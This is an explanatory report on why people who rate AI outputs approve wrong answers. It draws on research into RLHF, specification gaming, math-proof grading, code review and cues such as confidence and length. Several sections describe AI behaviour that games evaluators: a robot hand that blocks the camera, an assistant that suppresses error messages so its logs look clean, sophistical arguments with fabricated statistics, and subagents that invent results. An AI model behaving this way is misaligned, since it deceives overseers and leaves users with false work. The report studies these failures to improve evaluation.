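# Why human evaluators accept AI outputs that are wrong or break the rules

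## What an evaluator judges and how a wrong rating is counted

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge their outputs. Paid annotators rate answers, programmers review generated code, and specialists check proofs. The companies use these judgments to measure a model and often to train it further. Even competent people who are trying hard sometimes approve outputs that are false, badly argued or contrary to the instructions.

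In one such case, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten problems from their own mathematical research in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten. Experts commented on some of the attempts, and for some problems people at the company chose the best of several proofs. When OpenAI posted the results on 14 February 2026, it believed that its proof for problem 2, a question in representation theory, was likely correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the problem-setters' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded the company that the proof was wrong.

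### Specifications and how outputs miss them

An output meets its specification if it is correct, follows the instructions and keeps to the stated rules. An output that fails any of these is out of specification, whether or not anyone notices. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes between the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes down so that a system can learn the task, and what the system actually does. "Specification" here means the first of these. A system can satisfy the proxy and still fail at the task, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls specification gaming. DeepMind's example is a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies the right answers from a classmate.

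Some outputs are confidently wrong: they present something false with no sign of doubt. The First Proof team found that AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The systems have improved a good deal since then. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right on a third set of problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers of that round allowed negative marks for a wrong proof and gave zero for a blank page. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

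A sophistical output contains a bad argument that looks good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a reading test in which evaluators had to decide which of two answers a long passage supported. For a question about open-access publishing, the model produced an argument for the wrong answer, using what looked like quotations from the passage that named economists and cited gains of billions of dollars a year. Wen and colleagues class the statistics as fabricated. The evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

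In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians refereeing AI proofs repeatedly complained that the proofs treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that do not contain the claimed result. Two of the four systems based their proofs of one probability inequality on a pair of lemmas that were missing from the papers they cited. For one of these proofs, the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the key lemma. In the other, the steps from the problem to the lemmas appeared correct, so a reader who trusted the citations would have found little to object to.

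An output can break the rules and still be correct. In the same exercise, the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro demanded careful citations and the standards of scholarship usual in mathematics. Its solution to a geometry problem closely followed a published paper by the problem's author but did not credit him for the half of the argument it had borrowed. The solution still passed with a verdict of "minor revisions", because the organisers had told referees to give any comprehensible and correct proof at least that verdict, however bad its citations. The referees were applying a narrower specification than the prompt's. These kinds of failure can also overlap. A false citation makes an argument sophistical, and it also breaks a rule if the instructions asked for accurate references.

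### RLHF and three quantities that come apart

Ratings also affect later outputs, because developers use them to train models. The usual method is RLHF, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can respond sensibly to questions. They then collect human judgements of its outputs, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

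RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on example responses, and they can reward correctness directly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. But RLHF is still the main method for training on preferences and style, and Lambert describes its reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

At least three quantities therefore matter for any output, and Wen and colleagues give each a symbol. Correctness, R*, is what developers really want, and the best available verdict on it is the gold label, which usually comes from experts without a time limit or from a full set of tests. The human rating, R-human, is an individual evaluator's verdict, normally given under time pressure. The training reward, R-train, is an automatic score that stands in for the human rating, because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much.

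The quality of a response, the rating a person gives it and the score a reward model gives it are easy to confuse, but any of them can be higher or lower than the others. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes two of these gaps. First, if training goes on too long, a model may start producing nonsense that the reward model scores highly, because the reward model assigns a value to any string of text, even one that no person would find meaningful. Developers counter this by penalizing outputs that stray far from what the model would have produced before this training. Second, people may rate a correct or insightful response very poorly if they cannot follow it.

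A wrong output that both the reward model and the person approve is more troublesome than nonsense, which is easy to spot. Reward hacking means raising the training score without getting better at the intended task. When it also makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers, and its developers did not intend this, Wen and colleagues call the result unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry. They looked for it in an experiment that gave judges limited time, but other researchers dispute that experiment.

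In their programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. As a simple stand-in, they used whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Actual correctness predicted the ratings less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

Automatic scores can also differ widely from an expert's. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a proof that a human grader gave 1 point out of 7. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, gave it 7 points in all sixteen attempts with a full grading template, and an average of 2.94 with a sparser one. GPT-5 Mini was a general model given grading instructions and was not part of an RLHF run, but Lambert's chapter on reward models also covers graders of this type.

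Whether a rating can be wrong depends on what it represents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's judgement, annotators who supply evidence, and annotators who have authority over the matter. If people have authority over which tone they find pleasant, their rating cannot be wrong, because there is no separate fact to check it against. The error rates that follow make sense only where the rating is evidence of something the annotator does not decide, such as whether a program works.

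### Approval, error and false positives

Wen and colleagues use three rates. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that evaluators call correct. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs on which the evaluator and the gold label disagree, in either direction. The false positive rate looks only at outputs that are in fact wrong, and is the share of those that evaluators call correct. (In the paper's printed formulas for the evaluation error rate and the false positive rate, the training reward stands where the human rating is meant.)

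The results depend a good deal on small conventions. Evaluators in that study gave a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and only a figure above 50% counted as approval, so a person who was unsure counted as disagreeing with the model. Wen and colleagues also computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they compared the same questions.

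Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 50 are correct. The evaluator approves 45 of the 50 correct outputs (90%) and 20 of the 50 wrong ones (40%), so the approval rate is 65%. The evaluator makes 25 errors by rejecting 5 correct outputs and approving 20 wrong ones, so the evaluation error rate is 25%.

If the false positive rate rises from 40% to 65% while everything else stays the same, an average of 32.5 wrong outputs get through. Approval rises to 77.5% and the error rate to 37.5%, though the model is no better at the task. Both figures rise by 12.5 points because both now include the wrong outputs that the evaluator used to reject and now approves.

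A developer who sees only the approval rate will be pleased and cannot tell that anything is wrong, because a real improvement could have produced the same number. If the model had gone from 50 correct outputs to 75, and the evaluator had kept approving correct and wrong outputs at the original rates, approval would also have been 77.5%.

| Situation | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Approval rate | Evaluation error rate |
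|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65% | 25% |
| Wrong outputs become more convincing | 45 of 50 | 32.5 of 50 | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Model really improves | 67.5 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 77.5% | 17.5% |

Only the gold labels separate the last two rows.

### What gold labels cost and how they fail

Gold labels take a lot of work because someone has to do the checking that the ordinary evaluator had no time for. In the reading test that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people settled each answer without a time limit, on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the programming test, people wrote an average of 34 tests per problem.

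Research mathematics is even harder to grade, because a question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples. An answer key is therefore not enough and, as Abouzaid and colleagues explain, a human expert must do the grading for now. For the second batch, the organisers brought 30 referees to Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions of up to twelve pages, with two or three referees on each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten solutions for $117 in total. One of the best solutions from another system took a different route from the human proof, so comparing it with a model answer would not have been enough to judge it.

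Even this procedure leaves doubtful cases. A proof passed if it needed only "minor" revisions and failed if it needed "major" ones. A referee in doubt had to ask whether a competent mathematician could repair the fault so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair, and experts can reasonably differ on that prediction. Scientific American, writing about a later round of First Proof than the February one, called the threshold "somewhat murky" and the final scores a slight toss-up as a result. To get dependable labels from the second batch, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one system's error-ridden proofs entirely and, of the rest, kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This selection leaves out the proofs that are hardest to judge.

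Some errors in gold labels are clerical. *RetroChessBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconstruct the history of a chess position, at one point loaded an obsolete, incomplete draft as a reference answer. Its developers had to replace the draft and redo five grades. Test suites also mislabel a buggy program as "correct" when none of the tests triggers the bug.

The same argument can mislead both the evaluator and the expert. They then both record the output as correct, and the false positive is not counted. This would have happened with OpenAI's proof for problem 2 if nobody had checked it again. Measured false positive rates may therefore be too low for the most convincing outputs, and it is hard to know by how much.

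### Evaluators and users

An evaluator is someone whose task is to judge outputs, such as an annotator, a study participant or a code reviewer. A user relies on an output for their own purposes and judges it only in passing. If an evaluator approves a wrong answer, the mistake may enter a reward model's training data and influence outputs the evaluator never sees. A user who accepts a wrong answer carries the mistake into their own work, such as a report, a program or a later step in a proof.

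The same person can be both user and evaluator. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people enter their own prompts, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on such votes, and they note that this kind of feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on it. Developers who spot-check their own model are also evaluators, and they are just as open to persuasion.

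For a user who receives only the outputs that evaluators approved, the share of those outputs that is wrong matters more than the false positive rate. In the worked example, this share starts at 31% (20 of 65). It rises to 42% when wrong outputs become more convincing, and would have fallen to 13% if the model had really improved.

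## Errors that evaluators cannot see or have no time to check

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the researchers trained the hand on these choices rather than on a written formula for grasping. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers then drew thick white lines into the scene to make it easier for evaluators to judge depth.

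In the accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over the average comparison. To allow for slips, the researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Random slips tend to cancel out over many ratings, but the robot hand's trick is likely to fool everyone who watches from the same angle, so collecting more ratings only reinforces the mistake in the reward model.

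Christiano and colleagues anticipated a related problem in their other robot tasks. The standard scoring for these tasks penalises large torques (strong turning forces at the joints). A person watching a video cannot see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty to make the test of learning from human judgement fair. But the owner of such a robot might well care about the strain on its motors, and ratings of video clips would not convey this.

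### Rating a belief about what happened

Evaluators often see only part of what an AI assistant did, a situation called partial observability. For example, a chatbot may read several web pages before it answers, while the user sees only the answer and gives it a thumbs up or down. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches a system in this situation.

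Their account has four steps:

1. The system acts, and some full sequence of events *s* takes place. Its true value to the evaluator is G(*s*).
2. The evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file or a camera image. Different sequences of events can produce the same observation.
3. The evaluator forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), a probability for each sequence of events that could lie behind the observation.
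4. The evaluator values the observation at the average of G(*s*) over that belief. When comparing two observations, they usually prefer the one with the higher value, and the larger the gap, the more reliably they do so.

Ordinary RLHF ignores the second and third steps and treats the evaluator's choice as a judgement of the events themselves. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, and if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, the reward model learns how good the events look to the evaluator, which they call G-obs. The system then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the average of G-obs. They call this average J-obs. The developer wanted to raise the average true value, which they call J.

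Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can discard any error messages by adding a short instruction to a command. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate that log above one that shows an error message. The assistant learns from such ratings to hide its errors.

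Lang and colleagues define two measures of how wrong the evaluator is. The overestimation error is the amount by which events look better than they are, and the underestimation error is the amount by which they look worse. The researchers average each over everything the policy does and compare the policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best. They then define two failures:

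- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the evaluator (a higher J-obs).
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but is truly worse (a lower J). It spends something of value on making its good work visible.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification, the less familiar of the two failures, with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed but they get less done. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of Lang's, illustrates both failures with a child who has to clean the house. The child commits deceptive inflation by sweeping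 dirt under the couch, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Emmons told Filan that the group deliberately chose a definition that makes no claims about what goes on inside the system. A system that learns by trial and error to hide its mistakes, because hiding them earned higher ratings, counts as deceptive in this sense. Calling a system deceptive in this sense is a weaker claim than calling it deceptive in the everyday sense, and easier to test.

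### A worked example

Suppose two assistants each do 100 jobs, and the evaluator reads an error log for each job. A successful job is worth 1 and a failed one 0. Assistant A succeeds 70 times, and its logs show all 30 failures. Assistant B succeeds 60 times but suppresses the error messages for 30 of its 40 failures, so 10 of its logs show a failure and the other 90 look clean.

An evaluator who trusts clean logs gives A an average of 0.70 and B an average of 0.90, and so prefers the worse assistant. In the previous section's terms, the false positive rate is zero for A and 75% for B. B's overestimation error is 0.30, because 30 jobs in 100 look like successes but are not. If A is the best policy available, B meets both conditions for deceptive inflation.

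Now suppose the evaluator knows how often B hides failures. Of B's 90 clean logs, 60 come from real successes, so the evaluator gives each a 67% chance of being a real success. A clean log from A gets 100%. The averages are then 0.60 for B and 0.70 for A, which match the true success rates, and the evaluator prefers A.

General suspicion is not enough to get this result. Suppose the evaluator knows that some clean logs are false but not which assistant produced which log. Of the 160 clean logs from both assistants, 130 are true, so the evaluator values each clean log at 0.81. B still scores higher, 0.73 to 0.57, because it produces more clean logs. The ranking stays the same as long as the evaluator gives clean logs from both assistants the same positive value and gives visible failures no value.

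| What the evaluator believes | Value given to A | Value given to B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clean log is true | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |
| 81% of clean logs are true, whoever wrote them | 0.57 | 0.73 | B |
| All of A's clean logs and 67% of B's are true | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |

This fits a general result from Lang and colleagues. If the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved, including how often it hid its failures, and reasoned perfectly about it, J-obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. They call this case unrealistic.

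### Why one failure or the other must occur

The main theorem in Lang and colleagues applies when the policy that looks best to evaluators is not actually the best one. In those cases, the policy RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The gap between how good a policy looks (J-obs) and how good it is (J) equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J-obs and lowers J, so the gap must grow. It can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation together with the higher J-obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

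Making evaluators more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other. In a second installation example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the assistant can turn on a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not see. If the evaluator assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to produce the log every time.

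Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations of both examples, with a synthetic evaluator instead of people. The assistant switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the theory predicted. They then tested a corrected version of RLHF that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary RLHF had missed it, though the researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck. The corrected version failed in the error-hiding example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so collecting more ratings cannot show which behaviour the evaluator would prefer.

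These results show that an incentive exists, but they don't measure how often real systems act on it. The theorem applies to policies that are optimal given unlimited data, and real training stops well short of that. On the other hand, the model makes the optimistic assumption that evaluators always weigh the options sensibly and are limited only by what they can see. Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

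### Errors that an evaluator could find but usually doesn't

In many tasks, the information needed to catch an error is available to any evaluator with enough time. A reviewer can look up every reference in a paper, and a programmer can trace every line of a code change. But an evaluator who doesn't check this information can miss the same errors as one who has no access to it.

How much this matters depends partly on how hard the task is to check. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) included a test of how well people check model answers. Participants read answers from language models of the time and marked each as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. The tasks ranged from easy to hard and covered addition, anagrams, local geography, science questions and reworking given information.

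Even among the easy items, the researchers found very few levels of difficulty at which people accepted wrong answers rarely enough for the model to be called safe to rely on. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are straightforward to check. Anyone can compare the letters of an anagram, even one they could not have solved. The models in the study are now far out of date, so its results are weak evidence of how often current systems are wrong. But they do suggest that people may not check an answer properly even when the question is easy.

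Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing in the output points to them. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a literature review that an AI model wrote from papers the researchers had chosen. The review seemed competent at first, but the researchers then found that it had left out eleven of the assigned papers. A reader could discover this only by comparing the review with the list of papers.

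Fabricated citations are easier to find, since a search will usually show whether a paper exists, but they still get through expert review. In January 2026, TechCrunch reported that GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 51 of them. Those 51 papers were only about 1% of the total, but each had passed review by several specialists. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and the organisers noted that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

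Workload partly explains why reviewers miss errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Two human-written NeurIPS submissions in their study had 69 and 52 references. At a minute or two each, looking up every reference would take an hour or more per paper, on top of the time needed to assess the arguments. Kostakos (2026) argues in a position paper, *Ignore the Writing*, that reviewers have long taken clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and that this shortcut fails once AI can write the prose.

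Even careful reviewers cover only part of a paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised by AI reviewers but not by human reviewers to be correct. Pairs of human reviewers also had little overlap in the points they raised (3.4%). Some of the missed points were surely minor, and a reviewer may notice a fault and decide not to mention it. Still, a paper that has satisfied its reviewers may be open to many valid objections that none of them made.

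### Code review when the volume triples

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how checking changed at a mid-sized software firm as AI output grew. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that time, the share that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

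The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
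| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra work therefore ended in approvals that left no record of what the reviewer had checked. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so these figures don't prove that anyone was careless.

The usual quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

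The merge rate measures approval, so on its own it is weak evidence of quality. Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after approval. If the company had suddenly begun to merge large amounts of plainly broken code, reverts would probably have risen. He et al. therefore seem right to take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

But developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault. Suppose 4 in every 100 changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of them, or 2. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 8 but developers notice only a quarter, they still revert 2. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also warn that the company may have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

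When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were just as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers seem to have given AI-authored code at least as much attention as other code, but they had far more code to read than before.

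### What expertise and time change

The outcome can be very different when judges have time and know the subject closely. Kirgis and colleagues took the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave them to AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments, and had to produce a publishable paper. The judges had written the original submissions and had spent months on the same questions.

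The two judges rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. One agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other judge, David Africa, thought that the experimental choices were bizarre and that the results came from choices made after the fact. A second run on Nguyen's question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar weaknesses.

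The human experts found faults and could also tell which ones were fatal to the paper. The agents had asked AI reviewers to criticise their drafts, and those reviewers had raised many of the same objections. But the AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious.

AI-written papers have sometimes passed ordinary conference review. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts that entered blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may be unable to tell whether an AI-generated finding is correct, new and useful. They also cite tests from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about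 half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality, especially if a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

The study does not show that experts with enough time reliably catch convincing errors. It covers only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach. Nobody gave the same papers to ordinary blind reviewers, so the study cannot show how much the judges' extra knowledge and time contributed. The papers were also not very persuasive, and recognising a weak paper is easier than finding the one false step in a strong one. Both judges complained about the writing, both papers broke the conference's page limit, and the agents had largely been honest about their negative results.

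OpenAI's withdrawn First Proof solution was closer to that harder test. The first round of checking missed an error, but people with close knowledge of the problem found it after several more days.

Evaluators who spend more time on each item also get through fewer items. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and that beyond a certain length, evaluation time rose in proportion to clip length. They chose the shortest clips that did not waste people's time on working out what was happening. They suspect that this choice hurt performance in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which short clips can be confusing. With real human feedback, their system never learned to beat the game's first level.

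Time and expertise are of little use to an evaluator who lacks access to the relevant facts. A robotics professor watching the same clips could also have misjudged the robot hand, and the improvement came from changing the picture. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied delegated some of their work to subordinate agents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught all five because it had instructions to double-check their work and was able to do so. If one of those results had reached the finished paper, even a judge who knew the subject thoroughly might have found nothing on the page to show that the numbers were false.

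## How confidence, length and agreement raise ratings of wrong answers

Evaluators often have to rate answers they lack the time or ability to check. They can rely instead on whether an answer sounds confident, how long and tidy it is, whether it gives reasons, and whether it agrees with the person who asked. Such a feature is a surface cue if it can raise the rating without making the answer more correct.

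To show that a cue misleads people, an experiment should vary the cue while keeping the answer's correctness fixed. Otherwise, a confident answer may get a higher rating than a hesitant one because it is better. Only some of the experiments on surface cues do this. Most of them also used models from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are out of date, though people's reading habits have probably changed less than the models.

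### What goes into an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked which errors lower a rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. A separate group scored the same texts overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

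Refusals lowered ratings most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request, such as a summary that misreports the article, lowered them much less. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals, and the crowdworkers agreed far less about them (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). The estimate relies on the errors that crowdworkers marked, so it leaves out any that they all missed.

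The same experiment suggests that people do not judge each kind of error separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then expect errors in an answer they already dislike. If so, an answer that makes a good first impression may get undeserved credit for accuracy.

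### Confidence

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the outputs by adding an instruction that the crowdworkers could not see. They instructed the model to respond cautiously and with uncertainty in one version, authoritatively and persuasively in another, and in simple or complex language in two more. Five models produced 1,500 outputs in total.

Changing an output's tone can also change how many errors it contains, so this design did not hold correctness fixed. To account for this, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves and used their verdicts to estimate the true error rate.

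| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative outputs had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones by the researchers' count, but less than a third as many by the crowdworkers' count. For every 100 errors the researchers found, crowdworkers reported about 57 in cautious outputs and only 9 in authoritative ones. Inconsistencies with the request followed the same pattern.

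These ratios are rough. The 300 examples covered five versions, about 60 for each, and the researchers acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The figures above exclude refusals, so they compare somewhat different sets of outputs. The remaining cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. But a difference in true error rates cannot easily explain the result, because crowdworkers reported the fewest errors where there were the most.

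The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts using Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical crowdworker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error.

Perceived assertiveness also correlated strongly (0.68) with overall quality scores. This correlation alone does not show that assertiveness raised the scores, since people may read a good answer as assertive. The link also varied between models. Raters found Cohere's Command 52B less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 at the same quality score, so a model can earn good ratings without sounding as sure.

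In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants estimate the probability that language models' answers were correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, which they call model confidence, and then asked the model to explain the answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model confidence.

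Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people and models could tell correct answers from wrong ones. They calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing. Model confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. For participants who read the model's ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that participants' estimates were further from the true accuracy than model confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right.

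In a second experiment, the researchers kept each answer the same but varied whether the model introduced it with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Different participants saw different versions. For all three models, each step up in expressed confidence raised participants' estimates, even though the answer had not changed. The results were more than 100 times as likely if the wording affected the estimates as if it did not.

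It makes sense to trust "I am sure" more than "I am not sure" if the speaker uses the phrases honestly. But the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little about how confident the models were. When the study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, Steyvers described this in a UC Irvine announcement (2025) as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

### Length and polish

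Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations in the same experiment. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave the answer and the level of confidence without reasons. People trusted the answer more with a short explanation than with none, and most with a long one.

The extra text did not help participants tell correct answers from wrong ones. They put the correct answer above the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word version, and the statistics favoured no real difference. Longer explanations made people more confident in correct and wrong answers alike, so an evaluator who approved every answer above a set level of confidence would approve more of both.

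In the outputs that Hosking and colleagues collected, overall scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. The researchers did not vary length independently of other features, so the longer outputs may also have had better content.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied polish in a more natural setting. They took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with those written by human programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% too wordy.

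In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT's answers were more formal and used more of the vocabulary that a text-analysis program associates with confidence and influence. They also expressed less negative emotion and warned less often about the risks of a solution. Such a warning can be the most useful part of an answer, but it also makes the answer sound less certain.

Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT answers with human ones and rated both. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven mentioned the logical and insightful explanations and the comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Two said the answers seemed trustworthy because they resembled a human's. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, though the researchers found no statistical link between expertise in a topic and missing its errors. With so few participants,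 a link would have been hard to detect.

All of these programmers ran code from at least one answer, and most looked up unfamiliar terms, but they tended to miss errors when checking took more work, such as reading long documentation. One of them said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong.

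Kabir and colleagues show that a third or more of wrong answers can get past programmers who are actively looking for mistakes, and some of those programmers mentioned readability when explaining why. But the study cannot show how much the style contributed, because it did not retest the wrong answers in a plainer style, and the human answers differed in content as well as polish. The programmers' explanations are also weak evidence, because people do not always know what influenced them.

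Style is also a problem for the votes on Chatbot Arena. Its ranking estimates a strength for each model, so that the larger the difference in strength, the more likely the stronger model is to win a vote. Since 2024, the site's operators have also offered a version that adjusts for style. It adds terms for the difference in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences)

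The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If two models are equally strong but one wins more votes because its answers are longer, the style term should account for the extra votes.

The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. People may prefer a longer answer because it covers something the shorter one leaves out, and the votes do not show whether they chose it for its content or its length. The votes also lack gold labels, so the adjusted ranking still measures what people like rather than how often each model is correct.

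### Agreement and warmth

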